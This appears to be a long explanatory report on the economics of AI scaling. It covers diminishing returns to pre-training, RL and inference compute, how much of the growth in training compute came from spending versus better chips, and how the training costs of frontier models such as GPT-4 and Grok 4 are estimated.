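The exponent is 0.178 with the re-fitted coefficients and 0.155 with the original ones, so ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by 34% (10^(−0.178) = 0.66) or 30%, respectively. Halving the reducible loss takes about 49 times the compute with the re-fitted coefficients (2^(1/0.178)) and about 88 times with the original ones. Cutting it to a quarter takes roughly 2,400 or 7,700 times the compute.

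The next table shows each step of the calculation from dollars to loss, using 4.5 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, 20 tokens per parameter and the re-fitted coefficients. The budgets cover only the computing for one run.

| Budget | Compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 4.5 × 10^23 | 61 billion | 1.2 trillion | 0.165 | 1.98 |
| $10 million | 4.5 × 10^24 | 190 billion | 3.9 trillion | 0.109 | 1.93 |
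| $100 million | 4.5 × 10^25 | 610 billion | 12 trillion | 0.072 | 1.89 |
| $1 billion | 4.5 × 10^26 | 1.9 trillion | 39 trillion | 0.048 | 1.87 |

The first extra $9 million lowers the loss by 0.055, and the last extra $900 million by 0.024. The lower rows are large extrapolations, because the largest models used to fit the formula had about 16 billion parameters. Reaching those losses would also require the developer to find tens of trillions of tokens of equally good text. Developers now also have better training methods, which reduce the compute needed for a given result.

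### Is this a poor bargain?

Thompson and colleagues argued in 2020 that returns like these would soon make progress unaffordable. They started from statistical theory, in which error can fall no faster than 1/√n with n examples, so halving it takes at least four times the data. In a highly flexible model such as a neural network, the number of parameters has to grow with the data, and compute grows with the product of the two. Halving the error therefore takes at least 4 × 4 = 16 times the compute.

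The compute needed in practice was much higher. On ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, the paper found that compute had risen with about the ninth power of performance, so halving the error rate took about 500 times the compute. That estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 130 to 15,000 times. The models also came from different teams using different methods, and compute explained only 43% of the variation in performance.

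"The Computational Limits of Deep Learning" concluded that progress along these lines was rapidly becoming unsustainable. Developers have since paid for much larger runs, using up to about 1,600 times the compute of GPT-3. These runs don't refute the argument about diminishing returns, but they show that budgets had far more room to grow than the paper implied.

Ord made a similar case in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). GPT-3 and GPT-4 each clearly improved on the previous model, but each took about 70 times as much compute as the one before. Ord argues that people in most fields would say a method scales badly if it needs such increases to make visible progress. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for each improvement, but they don't change how steeply that compute rises from one improvement to the next.

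Ord also calculates from Kaplan's exponent that halving the loss takes a million times the compute. This exaggerates the problem because it refers to total loss. In the later formula, the $1 million model has a loss of 1.98, of which 1.82 would remain at any budget, so the total could never be halved. Halving the rest takes 49 to 88 times the compute, which is still expensive.

Loss is also a poor guide to what a model can do. The re-fitted formula predicts a loss of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, a difference of just over 1%. Yet Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, an exam covering dozens of subjects, more than seven percentage points above Gopher. Gwern made the same point about GPT-3, which could pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions. Its scores on the standard language tests gave no reason to expect such varied and inventive output.

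Long tasks are one reason small improvements can matter so much. Suppose a model gets each step of a 50-step task right 98% of the time, and one mistake ruins the result. It succeeds in 36% of its attempts. If the error rate per step falls from 2% to 1%, it succeeds in 61%. For a user who needs the whole task done, the second model may be worth far more than the first.

Ord accepts that value may grow much faster than the technical measures. If a model could do a large share of human work, even enormous training costs could pay off. If revenue grows more than proportionally with spending, a few developers would probably each invest as much as they can. Gwern argued in 2020 that even a GPT-3 scaled up a hundredfold would cost only about a hundredth as much as the Manhattan Project. Scaling laws can't show whether a run is worth its price, because they don't include what people will pay for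 the result.

### Paying for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. A dollar buys less arithmetic in RL than in pre-training because the model has to write out its attempts token by token, which leaves much of each chip's capacity unused. Epoch AI assumes the chips run at only 5–20% of their top speed.

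Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring the returns. They found an S-shaped curve:

R = R0 + (Rmax − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^k)

R is the share of problems the model solves, and R0 is that share before RL. Rmax is the ceiling, Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and k sets how steep the curve is. Suppose a model starts at 20% with a ceiling of 60%, and k is 1. It reaches 40% at Cmid, 56% at ten times that compute and 59.6% at a hundred times.

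Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on mathematics problems, and it closely matched the results up to 100,000. They also found that the ceiling depends on the method. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%, whereas many other changes mainly affected how fast the model approached it. A developer with a poor method can therefore spend a great deal and still get worse results than a rival with a better one.

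Ord is pessimistic about the returns to reinforcement learning (RL) in frontier models. He relies on charts OpenAI published of how o1, its first reasoning model, scored on AIME, a mathematics contest for strong high-school students. With 100 times the compute used to answer, the score rose from about 20% to 80%. With 100 times the RL compute, it rose only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times the RL compute.

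Developers could afford such increases only because RL was at first a tiny part of their costs. If RL adds 1% to the cost of pre-training, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total by only about 9%. Once RL costs as much as pre-training, as a chart from xAI suggested for Grok 4, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord therefore expected cheap gains from RL to end after roughly one more tenfold increase. By a rough estimate, a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times the RL compute.

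Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied that this evidence is thin, because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes and the charts contain few points. Better algorithms can also make the curve steeper. Khatri and colleagues' best method gained more than twice as much per tenfold increase in compute as a common older one, although at much smaller scale than o1. OpenAI had little reason to economise on RL while it was such a small share of the total cost.

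Measurements from 2026 confirm that returns diminish but show that the rate isn't fixed. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small models on chess games and then applied RL with chess puzzles, which let them vary both stages cheaply. Before the curve flattened, each tenfold increase in RL compute added the same number of points to the score, a pattern called log-linear scaling. Models with more pre-training scored higher and also gained more from each tenfold increase, and a check on mathematics with a 1-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. For one small model, the best share of compute to use for RL rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. Because pre-training raises the return on RL, the million-fold estimate, which treats the two separately, may be too pessimistic for a developer that pays for both.

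Frontier developers publish little about this. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports log-linear growth with RL on the training problems, and smooth gains on problems the model had not seen. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted curves to part of a training run and checked how well they predicted performance later in training. The curves' accuracy depended on the mix of training problems and on the kind of task tested, so a developer can't assume that a forecasting method that works for one kind of task will work for another.

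Researchers also disagree about what RL teaches. Some think it only makes a model more likely to use methods it already has, so the original model could solve the same problems given enough attempts. Cheng and colleagues found evidence for this in mathematics, where RL usually improved the first attempt but often reduced the share of problems that a model solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the original model rarely solved, RL on mathematics raised that share from 34% to 51%. Shen and colleagues also found that RL brought out correct moves in hard puzzles that had been almost absent before, though it sometimes reinforced wrong moves too. RL can evidently add abilities as well as reliability, but how much it adds of each depends on the model and the problems.

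### Paying for longer answers

Customers as well as developers can pay for more computing when a model answers a question. A user can get a better answer from the same model by letting it write more steps, or by running several attempts at once and choosing among them.

AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, measured this with simulated cyber-attacks on seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Performance rose log-linearly with tokens used. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved it by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau, and the person running the model needed no special skill. In another set of AISI cyber tests, each doubling of the token budget added about the same amount to the success rate. If a doubling adds five percentage points, for example, then going from 30% to 60% takes six doublings, or 64 times the tokens.

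Newer models also did better with the same number of tokens. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps in an attack on a corporate network, and Opus 4.6, released a year and a half later, completed 9.8. This counts against Ord's suggestion that developers may have lost the ability to turn compute into intelligence and can now only give models more time to think. But the test can't separate the effect of larger training budgets from that of better methods.

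Other studies did find plateaus. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps, and made them keep working until they had used a set budget. Most improved at first, then levelled off or got worse, and some got worse from the start. The plateau depended on the model and the type of task. The studies may disagree partly because they tested at different budgets. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) concludes that tests with small token limits can miss abilities that appear only at larger limits, and may miss more as models advance. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, larger budgets raised success rates in the study by up to 25%, and newer models benefited most.

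Users also have to choose between one long attempt and many short ones. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compares the two using Elo ratings, the chess system in which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. If one side makes ten independent attempts and the other makes one, all equally good on average, the best of the eleven is ten times as likely to come from the first side. Using ten times the tokens on independent attempts therefore adds exactly 400 points. Four agent systems kept improving from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, but their gain per tenfold increase eventually shrank. Once that gain falls below 400 points, starting new attempts works better than extending one, provided the user can tell which attempt is best.

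A developer can to some extent make up for less training by using more compute when the model answers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much when it answers to match the original. If the original costs $100 million to train, the smaller training run saves $90 million, but every answer that has to match the original's costs 25 times as much. The saving is gone once those answers would have cost more than about $3.7 million on the original model. Frontier developers already spend more on running their models than on training them, according to Ord, so they have good reason to keep paying for large training runs. The substitution also has limits, because models with more training compute scored higher at every level of compute used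 for answering.

Spending on a model's answers can rise without returns diminishing. A person who works twice as long costs twice as much, and Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* predicts that a model's costs will also rise in proportion to the size of the task at first, then steeply near the limit of what the model can do. Better models raise that limit. Some of the extra tokens that users now buy therefore go toward larger tasks at a proportional cost, while the rest go toward getting slightly more out of a model that is already near its limit.

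## How much of the growth in training compute was paid for rather than given by better chips?

The compute used in frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Larger budgets account for roughly three-quarters to four-fifths of that growth and better chips for the rest. Chips have kept improving at about the pace of Moore's law, so training compute has outpaced it mostly because of higher spending.

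### When training compute left Moore's law behind

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* lists the compute used in the final training runs of 123 well-known machine-learning systems from 1952 to 2022. Where developers hadn't published the figure, the researchers estimated it from the size of the model and its data, or from the chips and hours used. They expected most of these estimates to be right within a factor of about two. Straight-line fits to the logarithm of compute over time show that compute doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months afterwards, or grew roughly 1.5-fold and fourfold a year, respectively.

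Before 2010, training compute grew at close to the rate of Moore's law, so researchers probably got more compute mainly because chips improved, while budgets grew little. The estimate of that earlier rate is based on only 19 systems, with a 95% interval of 17 to 29 months for the doubling time. But nothing in the history of chips suggests that they began to improve fourfold a year in 2010, so most of the later growth must have come from using more chips.

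Starting in late 2015 with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, a few companies trained some models with 10 to 100 times as much compute as other models of the time. Compute for these large models doubled more slowly, about every ten months. The researchers had data on only a few such models, though, and weren't confident that the models formed a separate group.

### OpenAI's trend and Carey's reply

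OpenAI had already published a much faster rate. *AI and Compute* (Amodei and Hernandez, 2018) estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet in 2012 and DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero in 2017. The original post gave a doubling time of 3.5 months, which OpenAI later corrected to 3.4. Doubling every two years would have produced only a sevenfold increase.

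Two months after the post, Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, replied that better chips could explain little of the growth. Compute was growing about tenfold a year, but its price had fallen tenfold only every 4 to 12 years. Higher spending had to cover the rest, so the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey estimated that AlphaGo Zero had cost about $10 million. After five or six more years of the trend, a single experiment would cost $200 billion, about 1% of US GDP. A company prepared to spend $20 billion would have to stop after 3.5 to 4.5 years. Even if new hardware made compute a thousand times cheaper than expected, the trend would last only three or four years longer.

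Lohn and Musser repeated this extrapolation in 2022. They projected that if training compute kept doubling every 3.4 months, the largest run would cost more than US GDP by June 2026. If compute per dollar doubled every two years, this would happen only eleven months later.

According to *On AI and Compute*, a 2019 commentary, the researcher Ben Garfinkel saw OpenAI's figures as a reason to doubt that AI would advance rapidly. He reasoned that if recent results had required such huge increases in compute, each increase had produced less improvement than people thought, and progress would slow when the increases stopped.

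Carey reports that Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, told a US House committee in 2018 that the growth in training compute would continue for another five years on proven hardware. Five years at that rate would have multiplied compute by about 145,000. The largest run in Epoch AI's list by the end of 2023, for Google's Gemini Ultra, used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, only about 300 times OpenAI's figure for AlphaGo Zero.

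Carey was right that the trend couldn't last, but it ended long before anyone ran out of money. A 2024 analysis by Epoch AI found that growth in frontier training compute slowed to about 4.2-fold a year around 2018. GPT-3's compute probably cost about $4.6 million in 2020, less than half of what Carey thought AlphaGo Zero had cost three years earlier. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that early deep-learning experiments were small for the hardware already available, so developers could scale them up quickly on modest clusters of chips. Beyond about 10^22 FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters, which took longer to build.

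The slower rate, four- to fivefold a year, has predicted the training compute of later models much better. At that rate, starting from GPT-3, the largest run would have reached 4–8 × 10^25 FLOP by the release of Gemini Ultra, whose estimated compute falls within that range.

OpenAI's measurement may have been right for its own period. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* found a doubling time of 3.7 months using about twice as many models from nearly the same years. But a rate based on a few record-setting models can change a lot with the choice of end point or a revised compute estimate. Epoch AI now lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP, about 1/250 of OpenAI's figure. On Epoch's list, compute doubled every 5.8 months from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, but every 3.5 months from AlexNet to GNMT, Google's 2016 translation system.

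### Splitting the growth since 2020

Epoch AI's dashboard, updated in November 2026, shows the training cost of frontier models growing 3.5-fold a year and, since 2023, AI-chip price-performance growing 1.49-fold a year. Compute is budget times price-performance, so the two rates together imply 5.2-fold annual growth in compute. This is close to the measured fivefold growth, which has a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. Some agreement is expected, because researchers estimate the cost of a run from the chips and time it used.

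To find how much each factor contributed, one can compare their logarithms, which add up where the factors themselves multiply:

share from spending = ln 3.5 / (ln 3.5 + ln 1.49) = 1.25 / 1.65 = 76%

A year of budget growth increases training compute about as much as three years of better chips. Epoch AI separately estimates, from its database of chip specifications and prices, that price-performance grows only 1.35-fold a year. On that estimate, spending accounts for a somewhat higher share of the growth in compute.

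| Yearly growth in price-performance | Implied yearly growth in compute | Share from spending | Time to get ten times the compute on a constant budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.35-fold | 4.7-fold | 81% | 7.7 years |
| 1.49-fold | 5.2-fold | 76% | 5.8 years |

If developers stopped raising their budgets, a tenfold increase in training compute would take six to eight years, as the last column shows. On the actual trend it takes 17 months (ln 10 / ln 5 = 1.43 years). Epoch AI reports that the training compute of the largest language models has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020. At the dashboard's rates for compute and cost, a factor of about 1,300 came from larger budgets and a factor of about eight from more compute per dollar.

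The split is similar to the one implied by Carey's 2018 figures, in which spending accounted for 75–92% of the growth. But it depends on the cost data. If spending on large models grew 2.4-fold a year, as an older Epoch AI estimate has it, the share from spending would be about 70%.

These shares describe the growth that took place, but chips might have developed differently if budgets had stayed constant. Nvidia, which dominates the market, would have had less reason to develop new AI chips so quickly, so the wait for ten times the compute might have been longer. But weaker demand might also have forced Nvidia to lower its prices, which would have shortened the wait.

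### How fast have AI chips improved?

Epoch AI calculated the 1.49-fold figure by adding up the performance of the 24 types of AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 and dividing it by what buyers paid, adjusted for inflation. The 90% interval runs from 1.36 to 1.66. Three years is a short period for such a trend, and the gains were uneven. Price-performance improved by 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

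A comparison over a longer period gives about the same rate. Nvidia's GB300, which began selling in 2025, costs 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 but performs about 200 times as well, so performance per dollar rose about 37-fold, or 1.49-fold a year. An earlier study by Epoch AI found that price-performance doubled every 2.07 years (1.40-fold a year) for the GPUs that machine-learning researchers typically use, and every 2.95 years (1.26-fold a year) for the top GPUs of any kind. Moore's law gives 1.41-fold a year, so AI chips have improved at near that pace, perhaps a little faster in recent years.

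The price of a chip also depends on who buys it. At the end of 2025, Google's TPU v6e offered about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, partly because Google designs the chip itself and pays only what its manufacturing partners charge, while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's large profit margin. A developer with its own chips can therefore get more compute from the same budget without any advance in manufacturing.

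Epoch AI's measure leaves out gains from lower precision. It multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number, so a chip that does twice as many operations at half the precision scores the same. The FLOP count of a training run does rise, because it counts every operation equally. Lohn and Musser found that Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, offered only 5% more full-precision arithmetic per dollar than the V100 of 2017. With lower precision, however, Nvidia's newest chips could train models two to three times as fast as those of 2017. The chips' share of the growth in compute may therefore be somewhat larger than the table shows.

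### More chips, faster chips and longer runs

The compute used in a training run depends on how many chips it uses, how long they run and how fast they work. Epoch AI estimated that, for large models since 2018, the number of chips grew 1.69-fold a year, the length of the run 1.53-fold and the speed of each chip 1.41-fold. On a log scale, extra chips account for about 40% of the growth in compute, longer runs for a third and faster chips for just over a quarter.

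These factors multiply to 3.6, less than the 4.2-fold growth that Epoch AI measured directly, because Epoch AI lacks some of the figures for many models. Among models with all three figures, the product grew 4.3-fold a year. Developers may also have run their chips closer to top speed. In a sample of 22 models, the share of top speed chips reached in practice rose about 1.1-fold a year, but Epoch AI left this out because the sample was small.

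Using more chips or running them for longer raises the cost of training, which depends on the number of chip-hours. Faster chips provide only part of their extra compute at no added cost, because a newer chip usually costs more than the one it replaces, so chip speed can grow faster than price-performance. The GB300 is 200 times as powerful as the P100, but a fixed budget buys only 37 times as much computing power.

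### Why a run should not last much longer than nine months

The simplest way to get more compute out of the same chips is to run them for longer. But a rival who starts later can use better chips and algorithms, and may still finish first or produce a better model by the same date. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) worked out in *The longest training run* when this makes a long run a mistake.

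Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and must finish by time T. If it starts at time S, it buys chips of the quality available then and uses them for the remaining T − S years. Let g be the rate at which chips and algorithms together improve, with continuous compounding. The useful compute it gets per dollar is proportional to

e^(gS) × (T − S)

Waiting raises the first factor and lowers the second. The product is largest when the run lasts

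T − S = 1/g

Counting only improvements in chips, Sevilla and colleagues found that the best length for a training run was 3.6 years. Including progress in algorithms cut this to 1.2 years, because a developer usually has to choose its training method at the start. Epoch AI later updated the estimates to threefold yearly improvement in algorithms and 1.35-fold in chips. This gives g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40 and a best length of 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. The interval is wide, from 6.1 to 14.2 months, mainly because progress in algorithms is hard to measure.

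The limit is also soft. By the same formula, a run of six months or a year gets about 94% as much useful compute per dollar as a run of the best length. An 18-month run gets only 70%, so waiting would clearly have been better.

The argument assumes that the developer buys its chips. A developer that rents a small part of a cloud company's capacity should instead wait as long as possible and then train briefly on many chips. The argument also assumes a fixed deadline, though a developer can often wait a little longer for a better model. Sevilla and colleagues answer that many developers start runs at different times, and the one whose run is closest to the best length will tend to release the largest model. A developer must also weigh a better model against the customers it could lose by releasing late, which favours shorter runs.

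Frontier language-model runs have lengthened about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. On that trend, they would reach the limit on run length around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If runs then stopped getting longer and nothing replaced this source of growth, compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, and a tenfold increase would take 22 months instead of 17. Developers could make up the difference by running more chips at once, which would use the same number of chip-hours but need more power and space at any one time.

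### The missing data since early 2025

These trends are least certain for the most recent models, because leading developers have mostly stopped publishing enough information to estimate their compute. Epoch AI's list of notable models includes only one closed language model, Grok 4, that an American developer has released since GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Most of the other recent language models on the list have downloadable weights, and their developers usually disclose more about training.

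Grok 4, released in July 2025, is still the largest training run with a known compute estimate. If compute has kept growing fivefold a year, the largest run by December 2026 should be nearly ten times as big, at about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, but outsiders can't yet tell whether such a run exists.

Company spending provides a rough check on the 3.5-fold annual growth in training cost. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. But these totals also include experiments and serving customers, so the budget for a single training run could have grown considerably faster or slower.

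## What does a frontier training run cost, and how is the figure worked out?

The most expensive training run with a published cost estimate is xAI's Grok 4, at about $490 million in 2025. Estimates for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, are $40 million counting the value the chips lost during the run, $78 million counting the cost of renting them, and $800 million counting the cost of buying them. Developers rarely publish these figures, so researchers estimate them from the number of chips, the hours they ran and what they cost.

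Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, made the most detailed attempt, using three methods. All of them depend on chip-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran. If a developer doesn't disclose these, researchers can estimate them from the compute:

chip-hours = training compute / (operations per second achieved × 3,600)

The methods differ in the price they put on each chip-hour and in whether they count anything besides the final run.

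### The value that chips lose during a run

The amortised method charges a training run only for the value its hardware lost while in use, plus the electricity. Charging the full price of the chips to one model would be misleading, because a developer that buys chips still owns them when the run ends.

The calculation starts with the purchase price of the hardware. Besides the chips, this includes servers, which contain ordinary processors, memory and links between neighbouring chips, and a network to connect the servers. Cottier and colleagues estimated that the server multiplies the cost per chip by about 1.64 and the network by another 1.23. An Nvidia A100 that cost $15,000 in 2020 therefore cost about $30,000 once installed.

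The hardware then loses value, mainly because newer chips offer more computing for the same money. Cottier and colleagues used a rate of 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, based on the improvement in price-performance, so hardware keeps 72% of its value after a year (10^(−0.14) = 0.72). They ignored breakdowns because Nvidia's warranty covers them. For hardware that has been available for t years when the run begins,

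value at start = purchase price × 10^(−0.14t)

cost of run ≈ value at start × length of run in years × 0.32

The 0.32 is 0.14 × ln 10. The second formula treats the loss as steady, which makes little difference for a run of weeks or months. Even for a full-year run, it gives a loss of 32%, compared with the exact figure of 28%.

Cottier and colleagues put the purchase price of GPT-4's hardware at $800 million and the amortised cost of its training run at $40 million. A rough calculation gives a similar amortised cost. It assumes that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on A100s, which became available around August 2020, and that the run took three months and ended in August 2022. The hardware would have been 1.75 years old at the start of the run and worth about $455 million. Over the three months it would have lost about 8% of that value, or $37 million, and electricity accounts for most of the rest of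 the $40 million.

Cottier and colleagues estimated the cost of electricity by multiplying the chip-hours by the hardware's rated power, the share of that power it draws in practice (75% for GPUs), a factor for cooling and power distribution, and the price per kilowatt-hour. On average across the models they studied, electricity made up 9% of the amortised cost, the chips 44%, the rest of the servers 29% and the network 17%.

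The choice of depreciation rate has only a modest effect on the estimates. If hardware loses value faster, each hour of use takes a larger share of its value, but the hardware is also worth less when the run begins. Using a rate of 0.10 orders of magnitude a year lowered the estimates by 15% on average, and 0.18 raised them by 10%. The price of the chips and the number of chip-hours are much less certain, and the chip-hours alone could be wrong by a factor of three. For a model trained on GPUs, the 90% range runs from 0.3 to 4 times the central estimate, or $12 million to $160 million for GPT-4.

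Estimates for Google's models are even less certain because Google doesn't sell its AI chips, called TPUs, so they have no market price. Cottier and colleagues estimated what a TPU v4 cost to make ($2,200) and what a GPU of equal performance would have sold for ($12,100), and used the geometric mean, about $5,200. If the true cost to Google was near either of the first two figures, the estimated chip price is off by more than a factor of two.

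The amortised figures also leave out the cost of the data centre's buildings and of acquiring training data. The buildings and power equipment are a substantial expense. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, servers account for 60% of the total cost of owning a one-gigawatt AI data centre, although networking and electricity make up some of the rest.

### The price of renting the same chips

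The simpler cloud-price method multiplies the chip-hours by the hourly price of renting a chip from a cloud company. That price covers the server, network, electricity, building and the cloud company's profit. Large customers can negotiate discounts, so Cottier and colleagues normally used the lower price for a three-year commitment, even though training takes much less time.

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024), in collaboration with Epoch AI, first published many of these estimates. It estimated that GPT-4 cost $78 million to train. On average, the cloud-price estimates were about twice the amortised ones.

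The cloud price is close to the real cost for a developer that rents its chips, but too high for one that owns them or has a special agreement with a cloud company. Most frontier developers are in the second group, so Cottier and colleagues recommend the amortised method for frontier models. The training run for Google's Gemini Ultra, for example, cost $191 million at cloud prices, more than twice as much as GPT-4's, but only $30 million by the amortised method, which is less than GPT-4's. Google rents out TPUs for far more than it spends on them, so the cloud price is what an outside customer would have paid for the run.

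Few developers have published both their chip use and their costs, so there are only two good checks on these methods. One is OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3. According to its training log, the run took 793.5 hours at $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million. The cloud-price estimate of $1.5 million was 25% too low, and the amortised estimate of $0.7 million was 65% too low. The other is BLOOM, an openly developed language model that had a grant of €3 million for the whole project. Its final run used 37% of the project's energy, and the same share of the grant would be about $1.2 million. The amortised estimate of $0.8 million was closer to this than the cloud estimate of $2 million. Both methods came within a factor of three in each case, which is about the accuracy to expect from them.

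### Adding experiments and staff

The full-development method counts all the compute that went into a model, including experiments and failed runs, as well as the pay of the people who built it. It takes much more work, and Cottier and colleagues applied it to only four models: GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra.

For compute, they assumed the whole project used between 1.2 and 4 times as much as the final run, with a median of 2.2. This raised the hardware cost of GPT-4 to $90 million. For staff, they counted the contributors the developer named and estimated how much of their time each had given. GPT-4 had 284 contributors, up from 25 for GPT-3, and the median assumption was that each spent a fifth of their working time on the model. Median pay was $330,000 a year, including taxes, benefits and company shares.

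| Component | Share of full development cost |
|---|---|
| Hardware (chips, servers, network) | 47–67% |
| Research and engineering staff | 29–49% |
| Electricity | 2–6% |

These ranges come from the summary *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024), but the paper puts the top of the hardware range at 64%. Of the four models, Gemini Ultra had the highest staff share, 49%, probably because Google's chips were cheap and the model had 941 listed contributors. Cottier and colleagues assumed that 428 of them typically spent only about 1% of their time on the model, but the staff estimate may still be too high.

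Equity makes up a large part of the staff cost, and without it staff account for only 19–33% of the total. Equity is hard to value when a company is young and private, as OpenAI was when it developed GPT-3. But even with equity excluded, an estimate that covers only chips and electricity leaves out much of what a developer pays for a model.

### What did GPT-4 cost?

The estimates for GPT-4 differ by a factor of 20, mostly because they measure different things.

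| What the estimate counts | Cost of GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Hardware value lost in the final run, plus electricity | $40 million |
| Renting the chips for the final run | $78 million |
| Hardware value lost over the whole project | $90 million |
| The whole project, including staff | about $135–190 million |
| Buying the hardware outright | $800 million |

The figure for the whole project follows from the $90 million for hardware, if hardware made up 47–67% of the total.

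*The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear* (Meyer, 2024, in Fortune) reported that Sam Altman put the training cost at "more than" $100 million. This best fits the estimate for the whole project. But Altman did not explain what the figure included, and $100 million is also within the margin of error of the amortised estimate for the final run, so his figure can't show which method is right.

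The most useful figure depends on the question. A company that wanted to compete with OpenAI in 2022 using its own chips needed something like $800 million before it could start, even though the hardware would keep most of its value after the run. The cost of the whole project is more relevant to an investor working out whether GPT-4 paid for itself. The amortised and cloud-price figures are best for tracking the growth of spending over time, as long as they aren't mixed. Comparing GPT-3's amortised cost with GPT-4's cloud price, for example, would roughly double the apparent growth.

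### Working out the cost of Grok 4

Epoch AI estimated the cost of training Grok 4 both from rental prices and from depreciation. It started with the computing time used, 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chip, which would have taken 51 days if all 200,000 of xAI's GPUs had worked on the model at once.

For the rental estimate, Epoch AI used prices of $1.90 to $2.20 an hour. At $2 an hour the cost is

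246 million × $2 = $492 million

and Epoch AI's median is $490 million.

The depreciation estimate adds the value the chips lost to the cost of their electricity. An H100 draws up to 0.7 kilowatts. Epoch AI multiplied this by 2.03 for the other equipment in the data centre, by 1.2 for cooling and losses in power supply, and by 0.75 because chips in training draw about three-quarters of their maximum power. This gives about 1.28 kilowatts per chip, or roughly 310 gigawatt-hours over 246 million chip-hours. At $0.08 to $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, the electricity cost between $25 million and $62 million. Epoch AI then estimated how long the chips would keep their value, given how fast newer ones improve, and charged the run for its share of that time. The median total was again $490 million.

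Both estimates use the same 246 million chip-hours, so their agreement suggests that about $2 is a fair price for an H100-hour but doesn't confirm the number of hours. If xAI used twice as many, both estimates are half the true cost. Epoch AI inferred the chip-hours from xAI's disclosures about the previous model, Grok 3, and an assumption about how much more training Grok 4 received. It warns that xAI's public statements are often vague.

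As another check, dividing the estimated compute of 5 × 10^26 FLOP by 246 million chip-hours gives 5.6 × 10^14 operations a second for each chip, or 57% of an H100's top speed in 16-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI considers 15–35% typical for pre-training. The estimates of compute and chip-hours are easier to reconcile if xAI did much of the work in 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the chip's top speed. If the chips ran at 25% of their 16-bit top speed, the same compute would have taken more than twice as many chip-hours and cost about $1.1 billion. The estimate of $490 million could therefore be wrong by a factor of two or more, even though the price per hour is fairly certain.

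### From $200,000 to $490 million

The table below shows how the cost of some of the largest runs has grown. Epoch AI's amortised figures are in 2023 dollars, and Stanford HAI also adjusted its cloud-price estimates for inflation.

| Model | Release | Compute (FLOP) | Amortised hardware and electricity | Cloud rental price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT (Google) | September 2016 | 6.6 × 10^21 | $200,000 | no figure |
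| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | $2 million | $4.3 million |
| PaLM (Google) | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | $3 million | $12.4 million |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | $40 million | $78 million |
| Gemini Ultra (Google) | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | $30 million | $191 million |
| Grok 4 (xAI), still the costliest in Epoch AI's database in late 2026 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | $490 million | $490 million |

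The cloud price is about twice the amortised cost for the two OpenAI models, and four to six times the amortised cost for PaLM and Gemini Ultra, which Google trained on its own chips. The two methods agree for Grok 4, probably because Epoch AI based that estimate on a market price of about $2 an hour rather than the higher rates of a large cloud company.

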